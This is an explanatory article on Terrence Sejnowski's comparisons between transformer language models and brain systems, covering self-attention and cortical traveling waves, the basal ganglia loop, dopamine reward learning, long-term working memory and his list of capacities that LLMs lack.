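# Terrence Sejnowski on transformers, the brain and what large language models lack

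## Sejnowski, transformers and the brain systems he compares them with

Terrence Sejnowski is a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute who helped work out in the 1980s how networks of simple artificial neurons can learn. Since 2022 he has compared the brain with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in papers, essays, interviews and a book. Most LLMs are transformers, a neural network design that processes a whole stretch of text at once and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Sejnowski makes two main comparisons. He compares self-attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to each other, with waves of activity that travel across the cortex. He also compares the loop that feeds each new token back into the model with a loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex. He has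 also listed what LLMs lack.

Sejnowski has worked in both neuroscience and AI. After a doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton, he retrained in experimental neurobiology at Harvard Medical School, and at Johns Hopkins he began training neural networks with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, as he recounts in a Salk Institute podcast. Their Boltzmann machine, which they published with David Ackley in 1985, gave networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections a way to learn. Soon afterwards, Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text with about 200 units and 18,000 weights (connection strengths). GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, took a trillion times more computing power to train, as Sejnowski noted in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022). In 1996 he, Read Montague and Peter Dayan published a model in which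 dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. He received the 2024 Brain Prize and is president of the foundation that runs the largest AI conference, according to UC San Diego's *The Brains Behind Today's AI Revolution*.

Sejnowski has a professional stake in these comparisons, though, because he studies both of the brain mechanisms he most often compares with the transformer, dopamine learning and traveling waves. In *Dynamical Mechanisms for Coordinating Long-term Working Memory*, Sejnowski (2025) mentions a recent award from the US National Institutes of Health to study the waves.

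### How a transformer works

Before transformers, the usual network for language was the recurrent neural network, which took in words one at a time and carried an internal state from each word to the next. These networks had trouble when a word depended on another much earlier in the text. In *Transformers and Cortical Waves*, Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski (2024) illustrate the broader problem of context with the sentence "The cat crossed the street because it was hot." Here "it" could mean the cat, the street or the weather. The difference matters when translating into French, because "il" cannot refer to the street. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave recurrent networks a mechanism, which they called attention, for giving more weight to the most useful parts of the source sentence. The transformer, introduced in 2017 in "Attention Is All You Need", uses attention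 without recurrence.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training sets those numbers, and words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The network also needs information about each token's position, because self-attention alone does not account for word order.

Next comes self-attention. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) explains them by analogy with a memory store. Keys serve as addresses and values hold the contents. Retrieval means matching a query against every key and then mixing the values in proportion to the matches. Training can adjust keys and values separately, so the features that make an item easy to find need not be the ones that make it useful once found. In symbols, the operation is

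softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. The product QKᵀ gives a match score for every pair of tokens, calculated by multiplying a query and a key number by number and adding the results. Longer vectors tend to produce larger scores, so dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax then converts each row of scores into weights that sum to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

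Suppose the layer is updating "it" in the sentence about the cat and, for simplicity, uses only "cat", "street" and "because", with scaled match scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the total is 9.39. Softmax gives "cat" a weight of 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79, and the other two about 0.11 each, so the new vector for "it" consists mostly of information from "cat". Because softmax is exponential, raising the score for "cat" from 2 to 4 would raise its weight to 0.96. These scores are illustrative; in a working model they depend on matrices learned in training.

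The term "attention" misleads people who come from psychology. Sejnowski points out that in a transformer it means the strength of association between words, which differs from how psychologists and neuroscientists use it.

Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel with separate matrices and adds the result to the incoming vectors. It then sends each vector through a feedforward layer, a small conventional network in which signals run only from input to output. A transformer stacks many such layers. After the last one, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In a cycle called the output loop, the software picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again to get the next.

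*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report that Sejnowski co-wrote, describes LLMs as having just two time scales: a long and expensive pretraining, and a fast phase of use that does not change the weights. According to the report, biological learning takes anywhere from seconds for getting used to a sensation, to hours for adjusting a movement, to years for lifelong learning.

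Sejnowski's diagrams show the 2017 transformer, which was designed for translation and has two halves. An encoder processes the whole source sentence, and a decoder uses the encoder's output to produce the translation one word at a time. His 2025 essay in The Transmitter, *Thinking about thinking*, still describes transformers this way. GPT-type models have only a decoder. The prompt and answer form a single text, and a mask prevents each token from drawing on later tokens.

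In an encoder, the vector for "it" can take in information from "hot", two words later. In a decoder-only model like GPT, it can use only the words before it, so the meaning of "it" has to be worked out in the vectors for "hot" and whatever follows. A person listening to the sentence is in much the same position. Transformers handle a sequence in parallel while words reach the brain one by one, which Muller and colleagues treat as an apparent difficulty for their analogy. That gap is narrower for decoder-only models than their diagram suggests, although these models still have every earlier token in their input available word for word, which a listener does not. The version of GPT-4 they describe could take in 128,000 tokens, or about 240 pages.

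### The brain structures in the comparison

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and perception, language, planning and voluntary movement depend on it. Its neurons form dense loops of connections, so its wiring resembles the recurrent networks that transformers replaced more than it resembles a transformer. It is also far bigger than the early LLMs. Sejnowski estimated in 2022 that a model with hundreds of billions of weights had about as many weights as there are synapses (connections between neurons) under one square centimeter of cortex, and that the whole cortex covers roughly 1,200 square centimeters.

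The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. Muller and colleagues compare these signals to the input a decoder receives from an encoder. The comparison does not apply to GPT-type models, which have no encoder.

The basal ganglia help select actions and learn sequences of actions from reward. Signals run from the cortex to the basal ganglia, then to the thalamus, and back to the cortex. Sejnowski compares this circuit with the transformer's output loop because both produce sequences one step at a time.

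The hippocampus, a curled structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, is needed to form lasting new memories of events. People who have lost it can talk normally but cannot remember a new experience for more than a few minutes.

Kinds of memory differ in how long they last. Working memory holds information ready for use over seconds to minutes, such as a phone number that someone repeats until they have dialed it. Long-term memory can last for years. Much of Sejnowski's recent theory concerns a kind between these two, long-term working memory, which keeps information usable for hours. He takes the term from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch. His example is a listener who, after an hour-long lecture, remembers enough of the talk and the slides to ask a relevant question.

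### What he has said, and when

LLMs changed so much between 2022 and 2026 that the date of each statement matters. Sejnowski posted the reverse Turing test paper in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023), the paper came out on February 17, 2023 in *Neural Computation*, where he is editor-in-chief. The paper's title refers to his suggestion that LLMs mirror the intelligence of whoever questions them. The paper also contains the basal ganglia comparison and the list of missing pieces. At that point he thought the basal ganglia might also carry out the brain's version of self-attention.

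Sejnowski's paper with the mathematician Lyle Muller and the philosopher Patricia Churchland followed as a preprint in January 2024. It shifted the emphasis to the cortex, with traveling waves as the proposed mechanism, but kept the basal ganglia as another possible site. MIT Press published Sejnowski's book *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* on October 29, 2024.

Sejnowski's *Thinking about thinking*, published in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter on May 5, 2025, extended the idea from seconds to hours by proposing that the waves temporarily change the strength of synapses. His paper on long-term working memory, from December 2025 with a revision in 2026, develops that proposal at length, though he says key assumptions still need experimental tests. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out in January 2026 after a workshop in August 2025, repeats that LLMs have no long-term memory and asks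 whether they need a body and something like an early childhood.

The most recent item, Eye On A.I.'s podcast interview *Is ChatGPT Conscious?* (2026), was released on May 28, 2026, but may have been recorded earlier. According to its notes, Sejnowski discusses what current AI is missing, including goals, reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and a constant self-generated flow of thought. The notes give no recording date, and they describe his book as new almost nineteen months after it was published. He had also been a guest on the show on November 22, 2024, less than a month after the book's release, and the notes to that episode (Eye On A.I., 2024) cover many of the same topics, including sentience, hallucinations and lessons from nature. The 2026 release could be a repeat or a new conversation with a loosely worded description. Either way, it is weak evidence of what he thought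 in 2026, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* is a better guide.

### The seven missing pieces

The 2022 paper names seven things that LLMs would need:

1. Goals
2. Long-term memory
3. Continuity in long dialogues
4. Direct sensory experience
5. A body
6. Independence from curated data and programmers
7. A long development

Sejnowski wrote this about GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and LaMDA, a conversational model from Google with 137 billion. Both are long out of date, so each item needs rechecking against newer systems.

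Sejnowski was asking for what he calls artificial general autonomy, meaning AI that can set goals, learn and keep itself going in the real world, rather than for better text. He granted that LLMs had already shown competence with language, but he described verbal intelligence in humans as the tip of an iceberg, with the machinery that keeps a body stable and alive underneath. A later model that writes excellent prose or proves a hard theorem therefore doesn't refute his list, and the model's lack of a body doesn't count against the prose or the proof. Continuity in long dialogues is the one item that does concern the quality of text, since a model that loses track of a conversation writes worse replies. Sejnowski attached no test to any of the seven items, so people can easily disagree about whether a given system has acquired one.

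## Self-attention, brain waves and working memory

Sejnowski's comparison of self-attention with brain waves starts from the need of both transformers and brains for temporal context, meaning information about earlier items in a sequence, to interpret a word like "it". A transformer gets this context by representing order in time as position in its input list. Brains receive words one at a time in speech and a few at a time in reading, as the eyes jump to a new spot about three times a second. Muller and colleagues suggest that traveling waves lay these inputs out across the surface of the cortex, so that the activity at any moment contains a record of the recent past.

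This departs from the usual picture of the sensory cortex, which goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. In that picture, a neuron responds to what is currently in its own patch of the visual field, such as a tilted bar. Researchers average its responses over many trials and treat the remaining variation as noise. Muller and colleagues suspect that some of this variation is a trace of earlier inputs.

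### How a wave records where and when

The visual cortex contains a map of the visual field. When a small spot of light appears, activity starts at the matching point on the map and spreads outward in a wave, along thin horizontal nerve fibers that carry signals at about 0.1 mm per millisecond. The center of the wave shows where the spot appeared, and the distance from the center to the front shows how long ago. If the front is 2 mm from the center, the spot appeared 20 milliseconds earlier. When several spots appear one after another, their waves overlap in a pattern that depends on the order of the spots.

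Neuroscientists traditionally describe the activity of a population of neurons as

P(x,t) = F(x)G(t)

where x is position on the cortex and t is time. F gives the pattern its shape, and G makes the whole pattern stronger or weaker. Suppose that each flash of light produces a bump of activity that stays in place and fades. A weak bump could then be the remains of a bright old flash or the result of a faint new one, and two flashes at the same point would merge. A traveling wave has the form P(x − vt), where v is its speed. The pattern moves as time passes, so its position carries information about time. Two flashes at the same point, 10 milliseconds apart, produce two fronts 1 mm apart.

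Muller and colleagues argue that waves crossing the map don't garble whatever else the cortex is processing, because they are sparse. In recordings and models, fewer than 1% of the neurons in a patch spike (fire an electrical pulse) as a wave passes. The wave nudges the rest closer to or further from firing without overwhelming the input from the eyes. In his essay for The Transmitter, Sejnowski puts the share at "a few percent", so the number isn't settled.

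If the waves are meant to explain language, I would worry more about whether they last long enough. The horizontal fibers add delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a reader's eyes take about 330 milliseconds to reach the next few words. A single wave in the visual cortex would be gone by then. Muller and colleagues list the "context length" of a wave as an open question and ask whether repeated cycles could extend it. Sejnowski points out that the time window grows from about 100 milliseconds in the first visual area of the cortex to about ten seconds in a higher one. Ten seconds would cover most sentences, but the existence of longer windows doesn't show that waves produce them.

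### Can a wave replace self-attention?

Muller and colleagues link waves to transformers through state-space models, networks that carry a running internal state forward in time and update it with each new input. The simplest kind follows two equations:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here u is the input, x is the state, x′ is the state's rate of change and y is the output. In the cortex, x would be the activity of N neurons and A would be the connections among them. B determines how the input affects the state, C determines how the output depends on the state, and D lets the input affect the output directly.

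If time advances in steps, Ax + Bu gives the next state instead of a rate of change. In a row of four units, A can then move each unit's contents to the next unit, and B can put the new word in unit 1.

| Latest word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | – | – | – |
| cat | cat | the | – | – |
| sat | sat | cat | the | – |
| down | down | sat | cat | the |

After four words the state holds the whole sentence in order, newest first. A fifth word would push "the" off the end, so the number of units limits the context. The matrix A is all zeros except for a line of ones just below the diagonal. Muller and colleagues are interested in this general type, called Toeplitz matrices, in which each diagonal holds a single repeated value. Cortical wiring roughly fits this pattern, since neurons tend to excite near neighbors and inhibit more distant ones, and the Muller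 group's mathematical theory links such wiring to waves.

But a transformer does more than store words. Interpreting "sat" requires finding its subject. Training could set C to read from one unit back, which finds "cat" here but "mat" in "the cat on the mat sat down". Self-attention can find "cat" at either distance because it compares the contents of the words. With A, B and C fixed, every word moves along the same path and affects the output according to its position, regardless of its meaning. Further layers could select words by content, but those layers would then be performing the function of self-attention. The wave therefore matches the transformer's input list better than it matches self-attention.

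Muller and colleagues are more tentative about self-attention than about storage. They suggest that it could generalize neuroscientists' concept of attention, which mostly concerns single sensory items, by linking items across time. Sejnowski states more boldly in his long-term working memory paper that a linear state-space model that generates traveling waves can replace self-attention, and that the model's matrix has only N parameters, compared with N² for self-attention.

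The parameter count compares two different quantities. In self-attention, N² is the number of match scores for a text of N tokens. The model recalculates these scores for each text, and its number of learned weights stays the same however long the text is. In the state-space model, N is the size of the state. The state-space model still needs less computation, because self-attention has to score about 16 billion pairs of tokens for a 128,000-token input.

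For the replacement itself, Sejnowski cites a paper he co-wrote, *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (Karuvally, Keller and colleagues, 2025). It describes a state-space model whose state rotates without growing or shrinking. The connection with waves is that passing contents around a ring of units is mathematically equivalent to a set of rotations at different speeds. Each input changes A and so changes the rotation, which allows the model to count. If the state starts at 1 and flips sign whenever a 1 arrives, its sign shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The model scored a perfect 1.0 on this task, against 0.13 for Mamba, a popular state-space model. On a task that required repeating a sequence, it scored only 0.20, or 0.45 when combined with Mamba.

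None of the tests involved language, and Karuvally and colleagues say the design still needs testing at the scale of large models. They also say a fixed A restricts what a state-space model can compute, so their success doesn't extend to a wave that moves every word in the same way.

Larger language models give a fairer test. Many of them use linear attention, a close relative of state-space models that keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found it comparable to ordinary self-attention on most tasks but worse at retrieval. Hybrids, which mix the two kinds of layer, predicted text better than self-attention alone for the same training computation, even with one self-attention layer in eight. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026), a hybrid with one self-attention layer in four needed about a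 quarter as much memory as self-attention alone at 128,000 tokens. According to *Priming* (2026), models with no self-attention still do worse at recalling much earlier text. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes how frontier models that use linear attention keep some self-attention, either in a few full layers or over a sliding window of recent text.

Two studies from 2026 show what the remaining self-attention does. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared a transformer with a hybrid. Each had about 7 billion weights, and their training was closely matched. The hybrid gave the correct next token a higher probability in most categories, by about 4% on average for content words such as nouns and verbs. Its advantage nearly disappeared where the text repeated an earlier phrase, and the transformer was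 better at choosing the right closing bracket.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two small hybrid models read a passage, then deleted either the self-attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state. With only the keys and values, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up specific items. With only the recurrent state, accuracy fell to zero. Because deleting part of a model's memory could itself cause failures, the researchers also combined the keys and values from one passage with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the models answered with the fact from the first passage in the language specified in the second.

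So recurrent layers can replace most self-attention layers, and the resulting models are often better. But they don't replace self-attention's ability to look up a particular earlier item by its content, which the four-unit wave also lacks.

If brains need that kind of lookup, some other circuit may provide it. Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, propose one that runs between the cortex and the thalamus. In their model, neurons in the upper layers of the cortex compare a key and a query that arrive from the thalamus on different branches of the same cell. The result raises or lowers the activity of deeper neurons, which carry the values. Other deep neurons add up these weighted values and send the total back to the thalamus.

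Unlike the wave, the circuit selects by content, but it needs n² small columns of neurons to process n tokens. Granier and Senn estimate that the whisker area of a rodent's cortex has room for about 33 groups of 33 columns, enough for 33 tokens. They use linear attention because softmax looks hard for neurons to compute, and they leave open how synapses would learn the weights. They don't claim that brains implement transformers. They also call traveling waves an "elegant" way to encode the past, so the two accounts could fit together, with waves holding the sequence and cortico-thalamic circuits selecting from it.

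### Do the waves compute anything?

Some neuroscientists think the waves are a byproduct of other activity and do nothing themselves. Sejnowski admits that it has been hard to interest people in the waves because they have no known function.

Part of the case for a function comes from simulations. Muller and colleagues describe a network with two features of the visual cortex, local connections and delays that grow with distance. It learned to predict visual input a short time ahead. When the researchers shuffled its connections, it could no longer predict accurately, even after retraining. The network's predictions therefore depended on the layout of its connections, but this does not show that the cortex uses its own layout for the same purpose.

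Muller and colleagues also report that networks with waves learned almost two orders of magnitude faster than randomly connected ones. The figure appears to come from *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023), which Keller and Welling wrote with colleagues including Muller and Sejnowski. Their network works much like the four units above. In one task, it read a long list of numbers and had to add the two that were marked. With 100 numbers, the wave network took 300 training steps and the comparison network took 14,000, a 47-fold difference. With 200 or 400 numbers, the difference was 22- to 30-fold, and with 700 or more, the comparison network never learned the task.

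These are big gains, though "almost two orders" is generous. At the start of training, each unit in the comparison network fed only itself, rather than being randomly connected to others, so activity stayed in place. The comparison is therefore a good test of moving against stationary activity, but a weaker test of waves against other kinds of wiring. The wave network's lead was also not as clear on every task. It learned to classify handwritten digits sooner, but the comparison network ended up slightly more accurate (98.5% against 97.6%). Keller and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, and note that an early state-space language model had a shifting structure much like theirs, which Mamba and other successors dropped.

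The evidence from animals concerns perception. Zachary Davis, Muller, Sejnowski and others reported in 2020 that spontaneous waves pass through a motion-sensitive area of the marmoset's visual cortex and affect how strongly its neurons respond to faint stimuli. The monkeys were more likely to report a faint stimulus when it coincided with the phase of the wave that brings neurons closer to firing. Waves made no difference to stimuli that were easy to see. Waves are therefore linked to behavior through their effect on sensitivity to faint stimuli, which is a separate claim from their providing a memory for sequences.

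A review by Muller, John Reynolds and colleagues, summarized in the Salk Institute's *Why do we have traveling brain waves?* (2026), makes that claim among others. It proposes that waves turn recent input into an internal representation, generate short-term predictions, store and replay events, and modulate perception. To test directly whether present activity holds past input, Sejnowski suggests training a network on recordings from many neurons to reconstruct earlier frames of a film. He predicts that the network will recover frames from further back when the recordings come from higher brain areas. Success would show that the activity contains information about past input, but finding out whether the brain uses that information would take another experiment that disturbs the waves.

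### Memory that lasts for hours

Sejnowski estimates that waves can keep a memory going for up to a minute with rehearsal, so they can't by themselves explain how a listener remembers an hour-long lecture. He proposes that passing waves leave temporary changes in the synapses.

Sejnowski's proposed mechanism is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). A synapse gets stronger if its input arrives within about ten milliseconds before the neuron fires, and weaker if the input arrives just after. In slices of cortex, 50 or more pairings of input and firing produce lasting changes, while the changes from fewer pairings fade over minutes to hours. Sejnowski proposes that STDP mainly serves temporary memory, though most researchers regard it as a mechanism for long-term memory.

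Such a mechanism needs precise timing. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into cortical neurons and found that the neurons spiked at the same moments each time, to within about a millisecond. Other researchers later found that spikes in living monkeys were precise to about three milliseconds. Sejnowski suggests that a wave could supply the right interval for STDP by exciting both a neuron and the inhibitory cells around it. The inhibition briefly silences the neuron, which then rebounds and fires a few milliseconds after the original input. Waves also tend to come in bursts of 10 to 40 cycles per second, the range experimenters use to induce STDP.

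The same cortex would then have two tiers of activity. The first handles perception and movement, using firing rates and large, stable synapses. The second handles thinking and planning, using the timing of spikes and the small, changeable synapses that make up the majority. Sejnowski estimates the scale of the second tier from a cortical column of 100,000 neurons. If 1% of them spike in a wave, 1,000 neurons are active, and since about 10% of neurons have connections in both directions, around 100 could strengthen their links together. The estimate is rough, since 3% spiking would give 300. And if the 10% refers to pairs of neurons, each spiking neuron has about 100 partners among the 1,000, which is different from one group of 100 all connected to each other.

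Sejnowski draws one argument from absence seizures, in which a child stares blankly for 10 to 20 seconds while abnormal activity sweeps the cortex, then resumes the conversation where it stopped. A memory that depended on continuous activity should not survive the seizure, but one held in synapses could. Because the interruption lasts only seconds, it is limited evidence for a theory about memory over hours.

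STDP is the weakest part of Sejnowski's argument, and he concedes that it "remains elusive in vivo" (in living brains). For evidence, he relies partly on experiments with ketamine, which blocks the NMDA receptors that STDP requires. Low doses in monkeys disrupted sequences of neural activity and impaired working memory in virtual-reality tasks, but left perception and movement intact. Working memory recovered once the drug had cleared.

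These findings fit his theory, but they also fit other explanations. Ketamine also weakens inhibition in the cortex, and some NMDA receptors stay open for 300 to 400 milliseconds, which could help neurons sustain their activity without any change in the synapses. Sejnowski proposes blocking STDP reversibly with ketamine or similar drugs to see whether long-term working memory fails. The timing of the dose would matter because, if the memory lies in synapses that have already changed, a drug that prevents new changes should impair memory more if given during the lecture than after it.

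Language models now contain something like this second tier. Linear attention multiplies each key by its value and adds the result to a running table, whose entries act as temporary connection strengths that change with new text. This kind of memory seems to keep the gist better than the details. Afendulev and colleagues gave their hybrids a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then left them with only the recurrent state. The models often wrongly identified "sleep" as a word on the list, a mistake people also make.

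### Long dialogues

People rely on long-term working memory in long conversations, and continuity in long dialogues was the third item on Sejnowski's 2022 list. The complaint was fair at the time, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about ten minutes of speech, and lost anything earlier. An hour-long lecture is perhaps 12,000 tokens, and GPT-4's 128,000-token context could hold ten of them. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites a report on a later Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4, designed for contexts of a million tokens, or more than 80 hours of speech.

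However, a model can have the whole conversation in its input and still fail to act on it. Afendulev and colleagues told their hybrid models to answer only in French, then deleted the recurrent state. When asked which language it should use, a model correctly named French, but it answered ordinary questions in English. Intact models follow the instruction, but the damaged one shows that remembering what someone said is separate from continuing to act on it. Continuity requires both, and a larger context window guarantees only that the words are available.

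The 2022 complaint is therefore out of date on length. In a more recent version, Sejnowski says that an LLM's internal activity stops when the dialogue ends, while a person goes on thinking about it. More context doesn't keep the model active after the dialogue ends.

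## The basal ganglia, reward and goals

Sejnowski's second comparison concerns how the brain produces sequences. *Are brains and AI converging?*, an excerpt from his 2024 book, gives the example of a tennis serve, a rapid series of muscle contractions that becomes automatic only with practice. The loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia learns such series. He argues that evolution reused this loop for speech, and that when the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the cortex) expanded in humans, similar loops began to generate sequences of thoughts. These loops remind him of a transformer's output loop, in which software adds each new token to the model's input.

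### Comparing the two loops

Signals enter the basal ganglia through the striatum, which receives connections from most of the cortex. The chapter *Basal ganglia* in the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes two main routes out. One runs down to brainstem networks that control movement, and the other runs up through the thalamus to the frontal cortex. At rest, the output neurons inhibit the thalamus. When the striatum selects an action, it briefly lifts that inhibition and the signal gets through.

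Both loops work one step at a time and can use a lot of context to choose the next step. A transformer draws on all the text so far, and Sejnowski points out that the basal ganglia combine signals from many areas of the cortex.

The output loop, though, only appends a token, without estimating where that choice will lead. The basal ganglia learn how much reward each possible next action is likely to bring and bias the choice accordingly. Someone asked about a former boss in a job interview may think of several natural replies and will pick one that helps to get the job, which may not be the most probable one.

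The signals also return to different places. A new token enters at the bottom of the network, like text from a user, but the basal ganglia send signals back to the frontal cortex while it is still active. A speaker hearing their own words is arguably a closer match for the transformer's output loop. With practice, the basal ganglia take over routine sequences, which frees the cortex to deal with anything unusual, whereas a standard transformer runs every token through all its layers, however routine.

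### Learning what the next step is worth

The basal ganglia are thought to learn these values by temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton published in 1988 and that AI researchers also use. It adjusts predictions using the reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the reward the learner expected from the situation it is leaving, r is the reward it receives on the way, and V(next) is the reward it expects from the new situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

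Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and the fraction be one half. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the monkey's expectation just before the light stays at about zero.

| Trial | Value of the light at the start | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
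| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| After many | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On trial 2, the error at the light is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Half of the second error raises the light's value to 0.75. The error gradually moves from the juice to the light that predicts it. If the juice doesn't arrive once the light's value has reached 1, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Dopamine neurons behave much like this. In a 2024 episode of The Transmitter's podcast Brain Inspired, the neuroscientist Ali Mohebi recalls that the researchers who first recorded from these cells in monkeys expected signals related to movement, because people with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine and have trouble moving. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues instead found bursts of activity when the monkeys unexpectedly got juice. With training, the bursts moved to the cue, and activity dipped when the juice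 didn't come. The 1996 model by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski used δ to account for this pattern. In the Huberman Lab interview *Dr. Terry Sejnowski*, Sejnowski calls this the simplest algorithm imaginable and says that people use it when they try a restaurant and revise their opinion of the place.

Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged this theory in Science in 2022, arguing that dopamine in mice better fits a rule that works backward from a reward to its likely cause. Even so, the evidence for temporal-difference learning is much stronger than Sejnowski's evidence for the output loop. Temporal-difference learning predicts when particular neurons will fire more or less, which researchers can check. The similarity between the loops is in their wiring diagrams, and it doesn't yet predict anything about either loop.

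### Could the basal ganglia perform self-attention?

Sejnowski also suggested that the basal ganglia might do the work of self-attention itself, and he repeated the suggestion in his 2024 book. He left the basal ganglia out of his May 2025 essay for The Transmitter, but in a paper that December he wrote that the brain structures that learn the value of actions could learn the associations between words that self-attention provides. He also assigns this role to traveling waves in the paper, and he doesn't say how the waves and the basal ganglia would divide it.

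Learning from reward seems too slow to fully explain how the brain links related words. In Sejnowski's example, "Bob, who is hopeful, likes Alice", a reader links "hopeful" to Bob on first reading, without any reward. A transformer can do this because it calculates new match scores for every sentence, using matrices it learned earlier. Dopamine could plausibly help by slowly teaching the brain what kinds of things to look for, but some faster process has to link "hopeful" to Bob.

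The anatomy causes another difficulty. Self-attention returns a mixture of the contents of earlier words, but many cortical neurons converge on far fewer neurons in the striatum, as Sejnowski notes, so a lot of detail probably gets lost. The basal ganglia look better suited to choosing which item to use while the cortex stores the item itself.

Neuroscientists already have a theory of this kind, called gating. Groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex hold items in working memory, and the basal ganglia and thalamus control what goes in and what comes out. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer would develop something similar without being designed to.

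The researchers adapted a test of human working memory. The model had to keep track of two registers, each holding one symbol. Each item in a sequence named a register and a symbol, and the model had to answer "same" or "different" depending on whether the register held that symbol. The item also told the model whether to store the new symbol or ignore it. The transformer was tiny, with two layers of two attention heads (parallel self-attention operations) each and no feedforward layers. It was trained on 100,000 sequences.

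One model that solved the task perfectly used its keys to control what counted as stored. In the second layer, items marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and items marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When the researchers changed "store" to "ignore" in the keys of a single item and changed nothing else in the network, the model stopped using that item every time. Queries controlled which register the model read. When the researchers changed the register in the query, the model answered from the other register.

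However, some models did well without gating. Of 20 more models, five scored 100% and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of those five quickly passed both tests for gating, but many of the other models failed, some scoring as low as 49% on the tests.

The gating also developed inside self-attention, through training to predict the right answer. Neither the output loop nor a dopamine-like signal produced it. The result supports a similarity between self-attention and what the basal ganglia do for working memory, but not the similarity between the loops. Even the first similarity is limited, because a transformer keeps ignored items in its input and gives them little weight, whereas a closed gate in the brain keeps an item out.

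Traylor and colleagues didn't test with more registers or unfamiliar symbols, and they note that similar transformers had struggled with unfamiliar data on a simpler memory task. Later in 2024, Dongyu Gong and Hantao Zhang trained small transformers to recall the item N places back in a sequence. As N increased, attention spread over more items and accuracy fell. Self-attention may therefore be a cause of limits on working memory, but the study didn't test for gating.

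If gating is the right description, the two proposals are compatible. Waves could lay out recent words across the cortex, and the basal ganglia could select among them. But the cortico-thalamic circuit that Granier and Senn proposed could also select the words, and no experiment has yet compared this circuit with the basal ganglia.

Other neuroscientists doubt that transformers are a useful comparison for the brain. Anthony Zador, who worked in the lab next door to Sejnowski's in the 1990s, says they bear "very little resemblance to anything that I expect to find in the brain" (Middlebrooks, 2024, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*). He regards them as almost a counterexample to the idea that neuroscience drives progress in AI. He is probably right that transformers did not come from neuroscience, but a design that owes little to the brain could still arrive at a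 solution similar to the brain's, as Traylor's small models did.

### The first missing piece

Sejnowski wrote in 2022 that LLMs "do not have their own agendas". He proposed to remedy this by adding the reward learning of the basal ganglia to the loop between the model's output and its input, following the example of two game-playing programs. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, learned the value of backgammon positions by playing against itself and reached the level of the world's best players. Sejnowski says that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017, used the same learning algorithms as TD-Gammon with a billion times more computing power. This is slightly imprecise, because AlphaGo learned the value of a position from who eventually won the game, rather than from its own prediction one move later.

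Games have a built-in reward, which is winning, but developers had to find one for conversation. OpenAI was already training models on human ratings of their answers when Sejnowski posted his paper. More recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, also learn from problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers in mathematics and code, and the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

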